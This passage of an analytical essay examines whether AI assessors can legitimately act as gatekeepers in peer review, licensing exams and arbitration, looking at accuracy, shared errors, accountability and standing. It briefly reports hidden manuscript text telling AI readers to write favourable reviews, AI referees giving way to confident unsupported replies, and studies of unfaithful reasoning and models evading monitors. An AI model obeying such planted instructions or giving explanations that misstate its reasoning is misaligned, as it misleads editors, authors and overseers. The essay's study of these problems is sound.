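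The most useful evidence on accuracy is an audit of what the AI and human reviews asserted about the papers. It counted an assertion as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. By that measure, the claim was judged wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5 per cent), compared with 152 of 956 (15.9 per cent) for the human experts, about three times the rate. Assertions that nobody could verify stayed in the totals but did not count as errors, so the audit is a weaker measure of mistaken claims about the wider literature.

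In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026) objects that AI models reason in similar ways, so GPT-5.5's approval of Claude's work means little. He also doubts that the editors could judge scientific depth, since they had not read the papers as closely as an author or a referee would (EconoTimes says they had not read them at all). He points out that no study has tested AI reviews in an ordinary review cycle, where authors have to answer every comment. He thinks this matters a lot, because he has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing.

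Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays further complaints that the papers were mostly quantitative, that a language model had generated the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, and that the editors may have worked outside their own fields. He still believes language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and he runs his own drafts through one before showing them to colleagues.

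King and Worthington had anticipated part of this. They chose a judge from a different company and counted a win only if the judge preferred the same review in both orders. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when they also gave the judge the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. Turner (2026) adds in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they had the human reviews rewritten in an AI's style.

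These checks deal well with order, length and style, but not with shared preferences about substance. If Claude and GPT-5.5 both overrate requests for one more robustness check, rewriting a human review in smoother prose will not help the expert who thought the check was pointless. The editors' judgments are the better answer to Li, but there are only 30 of them. Even if they are treated as independent, they are compatible with a true preference rate from about 70 to 95 per cent. That is still a clear majority, and authors in these fields probably now get more useful comments from a good model than from most referees.

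That result is about advice, though. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a particular standard. King and Worthington did not measure whether either kind of review would help an editor accept the right papers, or follow what authors did with the comments.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington mention a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. They also describe the cardiology study by Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), *AI as a peer reviewer*, which covered 40 manuscripts. Two editors who did not know the source of the reviews rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

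Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, surveyed researchers who had received both human and AI reviews of their own manuscripts. The researchers overwhelmingly wanted to use AI to check papers before submission, not to replace referees. Li interprets the data as showing that they rated the human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

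Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally judge human reviews to be better than AI reviews. The AAAI-26 survey is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Li replies that the authors it surveyed did not have to rebut the AI review point by point. This is a fair reply, but it concerns how much work the comments cause rather than whether they are right. An author who has to answer 30 trivial comments can reasonably complain even if every comment is correct.

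### Scores and verdicts

Gatekeepers have to give verdicts as well as comments, and AI systems have done less well at verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, which publishes its reviews.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three language models with the human reviewers of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. All three models gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones. The human ratings also distinguished papers accepted as posters from the few selected for talks, but none of the models reproduced this distinction. It is unclear how much this counts against the models, given how little the two NeurIPS committees agreed about which papers deserved a talk.

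Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used a much larger set of reviews from the same conference. Detection software had labelled 21 per cent of the conference's 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated, presumably mostly because reviewers had used AI to write them. For the 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, they tested how well the scores predicted the final decision. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the average AI score.

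This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI reviews. Most papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more reviews makes a score steadier. The decision-makers had also read the reviews and may have discounted any that looked machine-written. More basically, the test treats the conference's decision as the right answer, when a second committee might well have reversed it. The cardiology study has the same problem, because its main measure was agreement with the editor's final decision, which the human reviews had presumably helped to shape.

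AI reviewers also score papers generously. In a simulation with 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found average scores of 7.3 from a GPT model and 6.1 from a Claude model, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. A journal could easily correct for generosity alone by raising its acceptance threshold, but a disagreement about which papers are better is harder to fix.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports disagreement among six AI reviewers that rated the same 150 papers. Three of them rated at least 96 per cent of the papers a weak accept or better. Correlations between different reviewers' rankings ranged from 0.15, which is close to no relation, to 0.66. Yet some reviewers were very consistent with themselves. Two of the six, when asked for just a rating, changed it in only 5 or 6 per cent of repeat reviews.

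An editor who tried only one of these models might therefore wrongly think it reliable, because it would give a paper nearly the same verdict every time, even though a different model would give a different verdict. An author's luck would depend on which model the journal had chosen, rather than on which committee gets the paper, as at NeurIPS, and the same model would judge every author's work.

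### What moves the score

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests on papers submitted to ICLR 2025 to see whether two AI referees reacted to things that should not affect a verdict. The referees favoured papers that appeared to come from prestigious institutions, marked down cautious writing, and gave way when an author answered criticism confidently but without evidence.

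Human referees favour famous institutions too, and a journal can guard against this bias in both human and AI referees by hiding authors' names. It can't hide how confidently a paper is written. The tendency to give in to confident replies is probably the most serious of the three weaknesses, because a right of reply exists to let authors correct a referee's mistakes. If an AI referee gives in whenever an author insists, stubborn authors do better than those who honestly concede a point.

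Authors can also manipulate AI referees. In 2025, some researchers were found to have hidden text in their manuscripts instructing any AI that read them to write a favourable review. Conferences forbid this and reject papers when they catch it. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, and AI reviewers' scores rose by about 0.45 points on average. This is harder to police because authors are generally allowed to polish their prose with AI, so they may not be breaking any rule.

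Human referees also respond to good writing, but an author can rarely try out a paper on the referee before submitting it. If the journal uses a publicly available model, the author can run it on as many versions as she likes and submit the one that scores best. The score then reflects her persistence more than the paper's quality. The model may therefore be less accurate in use than it was when tested on papers written before anyone was trying to please it.

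### When everyone makes the same mistake

Journals usually ask several referees, partly because their errors tend to cancel out. Suppose that five referees each judge 80 per cent of papers correctly, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right about a paper when at least three of them are right. The chance that all five are right is 33 per cent, that exactly four are right 41 per cent, and that exactly three are right 20 per cent, so the majority is right 94 per cent of the time.

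If five copies of an AI assessor replace them, each right 90 per cent of the time and all making the same mistakes, the votes are always unanimous, so the majority is also right 90 per cent of the time. This panel is less accurate than the original panel, even though each of its members is more accurate.

Real models share some errors but not others. Suppose five different models are each right on 90 per cent of papers, and all five share half of each model's errors. They are then all wrong together on 5 per cent of papers. On the rest, the majority almost always outvotes the models that err, so the majority is right on about 95 per cent of papers overall. Adding another hundred such models would not raise that figure above 95 per cent.

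Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than human reviews, with an average similarity of 0.88 against 0.81 on a scale where identical texts score 1. AI reviewers also repeated their questions. One Claude reviewer asked "how does the method handle" on 22 per cent of papers, whereas no comparable phrase appeared in the human reviews of even 1 per cent of papers. The difference in similarity between AI and other reviews was much smaller among those that people had actually submitted to ICLR, at 0.486 against 0.467 for reviews of different papers.

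Similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar errors. The scores are better evidence, but they are mixed. AI scores in this study correlated at 0.49 with each other, which is no higher than the 0.55 between the average scores of the two human committees at NeurIPS in 2014. But they correlated at only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers therefore have something in common that the humans lack, but these correlations don't show whether they judge quality better or make the same errors.

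*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Criticisms from two different AI models addressed the same part of a paper for different reasons in 20 per cent of comparisons, against 8 per cent for criticisms from two different humans. AI models seem to focus on the same parts of a paper, even when their criticisms differ.

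Human referees also share errors. They went to similar graduate schools and picked up similar intellectual fashions, and the immunologists who refused to believe in insulin antibodies did not make that mistake independently. So 94 per cent is too high for the human panel. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody has measured how often human referees are wrong together. Measuring that would require a reliable list of which papers deserved acceptance, and nobody has one.

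Shared errors do more harm when many journals use the same assessor. If a sound paper goes to three journals in turn, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of rejecting it, all three will reject it less than 1 per cent of the time. If all three instead use one AI assessor that rejects only 10 per cent of sound papers, but always the same ones, all three will reject it 10 per cent of the time. Each journal has halved its error rate, yet the paper is more than twelve times as likely to be rejected by all of them. At present, a second opinion often helps. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues. Cortes and Lawrence note that some variation between committees may be desirable because it can keep one type of paper from losing out everywhere.

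The best remedy for shared errors may be to mix human and AI reviewers. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared four versions of a Claude reviewer with graduate students who had reviewed each other's final projects in a statistics course. Across 72 projects, the two groups caught largely different problems. The AI reviewers caught errors in code and invalid methods of inference that the students often missed, while the students were better at interpreting results, following the argument and suggesting how to improve a model. The gap might be narrower or wider with professional referees or examiners, but an AI reviewer that misses different problems than the human reviewers do can be worth adding to a panel even if it is no better than they are.

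### Theorems and appeals

It is easier to tell whether an AI reviewer is right in mathematics, because a single counterexample refutes a theorem. *Proofs and Prompts' AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from recent papers and searched for counterexamples. The researchers had the counterexamples verified and sorted by severity. The study reported major errors in about 6 per cent of 656 papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026, and in 1.5 per cent of 137 papers posted in the following two months.

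The author, Tim Gehrunger, thinks the drop most likely occurred because mathematicians had begun to run such checks themselves before posting. He allows that a model may also have more trouble finding errors in arguments that an AI helped to write. The second group is small (1.5 per cent of 137 is two papers), so the size of the drop is uncertain. The method also finds only errors that make a theorem false, so it would pass a true theorem with a broken proof. Within those limits, readers don't have to take an AI assessor's objection on trust, because they can work through the counterexample themselves.

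In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Those researchers had varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted the precedents. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved more like GPT-4o.

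GPT-4o is an old model, and one simulated case is a narrow test, but the result would be hard to score even with a newer model. GPT-4o was more accurate than the federal judges if a judge's job is to apply precedent. But if the job includes noticing when a rule produces an unjust result for the person in front of them, the judges may have been doing it properly, although the experiment doesn't show whether they were doing that or simply favouring a defendant they liked. Lawyers have long disagreed about which of these jobs a judge should do, and Posner and Saran's data can't settle the disagreement.

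## Accountability: explaining a judgment and bearing its consequences

Accountability is attractive as a source of authority because people can ask whoever gave a verdict to defend it, even when there is no ground truth to check it against. But it also looks like the hardest condition for an AI assessor to meet, because nobody can fine a language model or end its career.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

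The word "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution, so Bovens proposes a narrower definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Under his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a parliament, a professional association or a boss.

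Publishing information does not make anyone accountable in this sense, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Some scholars would drop consequences from the definition. Bovens keeps them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. Bad publicity and the forum's power to block or amend the decision can both count as consequences.

A journal referee is accountable to the editor. The referee gives reasons in a report, the editor can question them, and the usual penalty for a bad report is that the editor stops asking that referee for more. This is a weak sanction, since many referees would be glad to review less.

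An examination board can face much more accountability. In April 2025 the State Bar of California, which runs the bar examination, disclosed that a contractor had used AI to help draft 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions in that February's test. The state's highest court said it had not known and demanded an explanation. Candidates had also suffered software crashes during the test, and the court approved a lower passing score and ordered a return to the national multiple-choice questions. The State Bar's executive director announced her departure. All three of Bovens's parts of accountability were present, though the board answered to the court, not to individual candidates.

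Candidates often struggle to get an explanation of their results. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same examination four times and asked to see his script. The accountancy institute refused. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, which generally gives candidates a right to see both.

The first difficulty with an AI assessor is identifying the accountable actor. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, asks whether the editor, the publisher or the vendor answers for an AI review that decides a manuscript's fate, and warns that everyone can disclaim a judgment that nobody fully owns. Bovens's definition allows an organisation to be the actor, so a journal could announce that it answers for every review it uses, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But to explain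 a decision, the journal must be able to find out how it was reached.

### Why the powerful owe explanations

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that it is more than a courtesy for decision-makers to be able to explain themselves. He starts from the idea that power over other people threatens their freedom and their equality with whoever holds it, so good results are rarely enough to justify power. Its holders must also follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation.

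Lazar then argues that nobody can meet these conditions in secret, because the community has to be able to tell that those in power are following the rules and have the right to decide. For that, people need to know who made a decision and how. He concludes that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the part that any computer system played in them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about secrecy, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement. In one of his examples, a state always uses its power well, but its citizens have no way to find out whether it follows proper procedures or has their authorisation. He thinks such a state is illegitimate almost by definition.

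Lazar's other example is a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. An order from a genuine constable would give you some reason to do it. But you cannot tell her from an impostor, and Lazar doubts that she has given you any reason at all.

The example of the constables is a good argument for publishing who has the job, but a weaker one for making job-holders explain their reasoning. If the town had published the names and a constable refused to say why she had singled you out, you would have grounds for complaint, but she would still be a constable.

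One could also say that the secret state's citizens have every reason to be suspicious but happen to be wrong. Lazar replies that equality depends partly on how people understand their relations with each other, so if you cannot tell whether you are being treated as an equal, you are not being treated as one. That is plausible for citizens and their government, but harder to believe about an author and a journal to which she submits one paper.

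Lazar distinguishes public authorities, which act in the community's name, from companies, which act only with its permission, and he allows that the full procedural standards may not apply to companies. A state licensing board is clearly a public authority, but most journals seem closer to companies.

His demands are also fairly modest in practice. The duty is mainly to the community, which must be able to request explanations that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. These can cover the whole system instead of each decision. A licensing board might therefore satisfy him by letting outside auditors examine how its AI assessor marks scripts, even if no candidate received individual reasons.

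One objection is that people often prefer accuracy to explanations. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a worse one that their doctor understands. Lazar answers that the drug is a special case, because trials can verify that it works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. A licensing board is only partly in this position, because it can find out whether the surgeons it passed went on to harm patients, but not how the candidates it failed would have done.

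Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, is more accepting of opaque guidance. He points out that people constantly follow advice they cannot evaluate. A child who keeps away from the stove because her parents said so avoids burns without understanding heat. Courts sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning, because they doubt their own expertise. Ferreira thinks we should judge such processes by their outcomes. But he assumes for the sake of argument that the process reaches its goal, which is what a failed candidate disputes. She needs some way to challenge that assumption, and she cannot tell from an average success rate whether the process failed on her own script.

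### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation of a verdict should describe what produced the verdict. Language models write fluent reasons for their answers, and reasoning models also work through the problem in writing, often at length, before they answer. Researchers call such text faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Claude's explanations that omitted the hint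 were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so readers could not judge an explanation's faithfulness by its length.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, traced the internal workings of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it had to end in 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. This explanation was plausible but did not match how the model had done the sum.

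These models are now old, and following a hint or adding two small numbers requires no written steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models had much more trouble concealing what they were doing when the task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. An AI referee checking a long derivation probably relies on the steps it writes out, so they are likely to be informative. But it can raise a paper's score because of the university on the title page without writing anything down. Wang, Liu and colleagues detected this bias with controlled tests, which are more likely to reveal it than searching the referees' reports for an admission.

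People are not reliable reporters of their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking people in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People favoured the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

Lazar answers that the explanations that matter politically concern which procedure the decision-makers followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike and whether they had the authority to decide. An official can answer these questions without analysing her own motives. An institution with an AI assessor can answer many of them too, if it records which model it used and what instructions and documents it gave the model.

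How much faithfulness matters also depends on whether the author can check the assessor's objection. If an AI referee refutes a lemma with a counterexample, the author can verify it, and it makes no difference why the model looked there. But if the referee objects that the paper is of limited significance, the author has little to check and must trust that this was the real reason, rather than the name of her university. Faithfulness therefore matters most for criteria that lack a ground truth, where accuracy was already hardest to establish.

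The second part of Bovens's definition requires the forum to be able to ask questions. Bhardwaj values human reviewers partly because authors can question and persuade them. An AI assessor will answer any number of questions, but each answer is new text that may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. The vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time an appeal is heard. AI referees also tend to yield to confident replies, and if a referee drops all its objections, the editor cannot learn from it which ones were sound.

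If an editor has kept the original inputs and still has access to the AI model, she can learn more about what caused its verdict by changing one detail of the paper and rerunning the model than by asking it for an explanation.

### The European right to an explanation

European law has moved towards explanations of this kind. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this gave people a right to an explanation of their own case, and in 2022 Lazar still called such a right "possibly spurious". The Court of Justice largely settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

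An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit inadequate. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result.

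Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This is close to Lazar's suggestion that the public's representatives can examine a system whose details must stay confidential, but the European right belongs to the person affected and exists so that they can contest the decision.

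It covers only part of gatekeeping, though. An editor who reads an AI review and then makes up her own mind has not made a solely automated decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a licensing board that nearly always followed an AI assessor's marks. It is less clear that rejection by one journal among many affects the author significantly enough to qualify.

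### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

Even a full explanation leaves open who should face the consequences. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that we traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted, so Matthias concluded that it may cause harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

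Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. Suppose such a weapon commits a war crime. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it could not control its choice. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that waging war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

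The usual reply is that someone decided to use an unpredictable machine, and that this decision was under their control. Owners of dangerous animals often have to pay for injuries whether or not they could have foreseen the particular bite. In 2024, Air Canada tried a version of the gap argument after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

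Gatekeeping also requires less than Sparrow demands of war. Under Bovens's definition, a person or organisation must face consequences but does not have to deserve moral blame. If a licensing board has to compensate every candidate whom its AI assessor wrongly fails, there is no gap in accountability, even if nobody was at fault.

Sanctions on the institution can work well if the people it harms can use them. Suppose an AI assessor saves a board $20 per candidate but wrongly fails one more candidate in every thousand, each of whom loses $50,000 in earnings. The harm averages $50 per candidate. If the board had to pay for all of it, using the assessor would lose it $30 per candidate, which would be a good reason not to use it. If only one in five of the wronged candidates could prove the mistake, the board would pay $10 per candidate, still come out $10 ahead, and keep the assessor. Effective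 sanctions therefore depend on explanations, because candidates who can't find out why they failed will rarely win compensation.

The law may also exclude the losses that gatekeepers typically cause. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. It would cover a patient's injury by an incompetent surgeon, though she would have trouble showing that the software that helped to license him was to blame. A competent surgeon whom the software wrongly failed would have lost only income, so she would need a different legal claim, probably against the board.

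Fining an institution does not make the assessor more careful. A human examiner may reread a script because she dreads having to defend the mark, whereas AI reviewers, as Bhardwaj puts it, "cannot be embarrassed to be wrong". But dread does not reliably improve judgment. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that accountability makes people think harder only under fairly special conditions, such as knowing in advance that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. A developer can have a model check every script twice. When a fault comes to light, the developer can correct it for every future candidate, while disciplining one examiner does not change the others.

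What the injured party wants from the person who wronged them is harder to replace. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment, and that machines will increasingly leave them without a suitable target. An institution can apologise and pay compensation, but it may have no employee who made the decision and can admit the mistake. It may also be tempted to unfairly blame whichever person was most closely involved. Having no one who can admit the mistake is a real loss after a false finding of fraud, but it seems a small one after an ordinary rejection, since few authors expect a referee to apologise.

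### Referees, jurors and judges

If binding decisions require accountability, we should find it wherever humans make such decisions. But several respected human judges seem to have very little of it.

Anonymous referees are the easiest case to explain because the editor knows who they are, can ask them to justify a claim, and puts her own name to the decision. Without an editor, nobody the author could identify would answer for the report. An AI review is in much the same position as an anonymous referee's report if an editor reads it critically and takes responsibility for it.

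Jurors are a harder case because, in the United States and England, they normally return criminal verdicts without giving reasons, and nobody can punish them for their verdicts. In 1670 a London court fined the jurors who had refused to convict the Quakers William Penn and William Mead. One of them, Edward Bushell, went to prison for not paying, and the chief justice who ordered his release held that judges may not punish jurors for their verdict.

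Courts have found other ways to make jury verdicts accountable. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries need not give reasons as long as the trial as a whole lets the accused understand the verdict, for instance through precise questions from the judge to the jury. Richard Taxquet won his case because only four of the 32 questions concerned him, and those four were too vague to show why the jury convicted him of murder.

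Judges give reasons for their decisions but are generally immune from lawsuits over them. In 1971 Harold Stump, a judge in Indiana, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and appointed nobody to speak for the girl, who was told she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth after she married, and sued. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the US Supreme Court held that Stump was immune.

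The Supreme Court had earlier defended this immunity partly on the ground that a higher court can correct a judge's mistakes on appeal. That is a good defence in most cases, but Stump's case is so disturbing because the girl could not appeal against an order she did not know about. Since neither the judge nor the rest of the system could be held to account, it is hard to see what legitimate authority the order had over her.

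So these decision-makers mostly rely on accountability elsewhere, but a jury acquittal in the United States stands without any. The jurors give no reasons, the prosecution cannot appeal, and the acquittal binds the state even if everyone later agrees that it was wrong.

The jury's unreviewable power to acquit doesn't justify giving most gatekeepers the same power. An acquittal protects one person against the state, and hardly anyone would let juries convict without review. A licensing board can do serious harm whichever way it errs, since failing a good surgeon ends her career and passing a bad one endangers patients who had no say. Parties to a dispute can sometimes agree in advance to do without an explanation, as US arbitration allows, but patients have made no such agreement.

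Like referees and jurors, an AI assessor could rely on accountability elsewhere in the system, but that system would have to be stronger. A jury hears one case, so a prejudiced jury affects only one verdict. An AI assessor with the same prejudice could repeat it in every case it judges, and an appeals process designed to catch occasional mistakes might miss a consistent one.

### An audit that nobody signed

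In late October 2026 a website used AI to judge a large body of research, and no one answered for the result. The research was by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for their estimates of inequality and their support for taxing great wealth. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, whose author is anonymous, reports 2,035 problems in 138 of their papers. It rates 147 of these problems as serious enough to change a headline number and finds at least one such problem in 69 per cent of the papers.

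Two AI agents, one using Claude Opus 5.5 and the other GPT-6 Astra, examined each paper separately and recalculated its main results from the authors' data. A third agent then tried to refute each objection and discarded those it could refute. Of the 722 major and moderate errors with a clear direction, 703 made the paper's claim look stronger than it should.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised the audit on his blog, calling it extensive and thorough. He thanked an anonymous reader for the work and called for "a radical revaluation" of the research and the policy arguments built on it. Kelkar (2026), a Berkeley colleague of Saez and Zucman, reports in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the auditor released no code or data that would let anyone check the audit. Zucman called the audit's promotion a hit job. He pointed out that his and Saez's code and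 data are public and that other researchers have scrutinised their work for years.

The best argument for taking the audit seriously is that a reason can be good whoever gives it. According to the audit, a paper by Tippet and Zucman on a proposed British wealth tax assumes that everyone worth more than £100 million already pays income tax equal to 0.2 per cent of their wealth, while the study it cites assumes 1.2 per cent for those worth up to £1 billion. With the cited figure, the tax would raise about £8 billion instead of £10 billion. Anyone can check this against the two papers. A critic may also have decent motives for staying anonymous, as referees do.

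Saez and Zucman's defenders also cannot dismiss the findings just because AI produced them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many known errors AI systems could find in economics papers. The first reasoning models caught about 30 per cent. By July 2026 the best system caught 99 per cent in papers containing a single error. But this figure does not count false alarms, which worry an audited author most.

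Readers cannot assess other findings without the auditor's cooperation. For one paper, the finding was that "we could not rebuild the paper's numbers from the public data files". That might be the authors' fault or the agents', and nobody can tell which without the agents' code. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., whom Kelkar quotes, is generally hopeful about AI replication, but he thinks the missing code is enough reason to ignore the whole exercise.

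The totals are hard to interpret as well, because the audit has no comparison group. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) cites an exercise in which *The Economist* and the research-checking firm Refine used AI models, with a human checking for serious errors, to review 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals. They flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, compared with 15 per paper in the audit, but found a grave error in only one paper in ten. The two exercises surely defined a serious error differently, so comparing them can't show whether Saez and Zucman are unusually careless. The 97 per cent figure for direction also lacks a comparison, because nobody has published the equivalent figure for other economists. In addition, the adjudicating agent graded problems by how far they undermined each paper's claim, which may have favoured problems that point one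 way.

Such numbers can still do damage when people repeat them. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) warns that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for unsuitable purposes, and that the output of AI evaluation tools is especially prone to this. A list of leads for a specialist to follow up can easily become a score that the public uses to decide whom to believe.

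The burden of answering also falls more heavily on Saez and Zucman, who would need about a year of full-time work to spend an hour on each problem. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, observes that whoever made a claim used to be the first person expected to answer for it, partly because they had spent months on the work and knew it better than anyone. The anonymous auditor may not have that knowledge. Even if the auditor had signed the work, Zucman might only have been able to argue with someone who had to ask the agents what they meant.

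Some AI-generated criticism of published research is signed. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI system on the published data and code for 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Because they signed the work and made the system open source, an author who disputes a finding knows whom to contact and can rerun the system.

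Saez and Zucman have also long had named critics. Auten and Splinter published much lower estimates of top incomes in 2024. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) replied in August with *Income Inequality in the United States*, which identifies eight differences of method that explain three-quarters of the gap between the two studies' estimates of the top 1 per cent's income share. This two-year exchange has not ended the dispute, but readers can now see which assumptions they must accept to side with either camp.

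Kelkar thinks nothing came of the quarrel over the audit, which seems too harsh if even a few of the checkable findings are right. Anyone may publish criticism, and an anonymous website has no power over Saez and Zucman, so they can correct any real errors and ignore the rest. But a journal that retracted one of their papers because of the audit would owe them an explanation. For any finding that depended on the agents' unpublished calculations, the journal would have to redo the calculations before it could explain its decision.

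## Standing: who is entitled to make the decision

Suppose an examiner leaves a bar examination script on a train. A passenger who is an excellent lawyer, and who once sat the same examination, finds it, marks it and posts it back. Every mark she gives is correct, and the total is a pass. She attaches her reasons and offers to defend them to the court that runs the examination and to pay for any mistake. The candidate still has not passed. If the official examiner later gives the script the same mark, the candidate passes because of the examiner's mark, not the passenger's.

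The passenger is competent to mark the script but lacks standing, because nobody in charge of the examination appointed her or agreed to accept her marks. Standing matters because even if every correct mark counted, someone would still have to decide which marks were correct.

Standing also gives wrong decisions some protection. If the official examiner adds up the marks incorrectly, the result counts until someone with the power to correct it does so. Lawyers therefore distinguish a mistaken decision from one the decision-maker had no authority to make.

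People acquire standing in several ways. A judge or a bar examiner gets it by being appointed to an office, and the appointment binds everyone under the authority that created the office. An arbitrator usually gets it because the parties agreed on him, so his rulings bind them and generally nobody else. A referee's standing is looser, since it comes from an editor's invitation, which carries weight because her profession recognises her as fit to judge its work.

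In all these cases, someone else confers the standing, so neither an AI assessor nor the passenger on the train could acquire it just by becoming more accurate.

### An award with invented sources

In April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court in Montreal annulled an arbitrator's award because it found that he had delegated his authority to an AI tool. The award's result was defensible. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

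Centre de Santé Osman, a company that houses adults who need care, claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority. The claim covered a period before its first resident arrived, when Osman said it had beds available but was not paid. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Their agreement gave Osman 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement, but its trade association, the ARIHQ, did not file one until August 2024. The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten, and the dispute went to Michel Jeanniot. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

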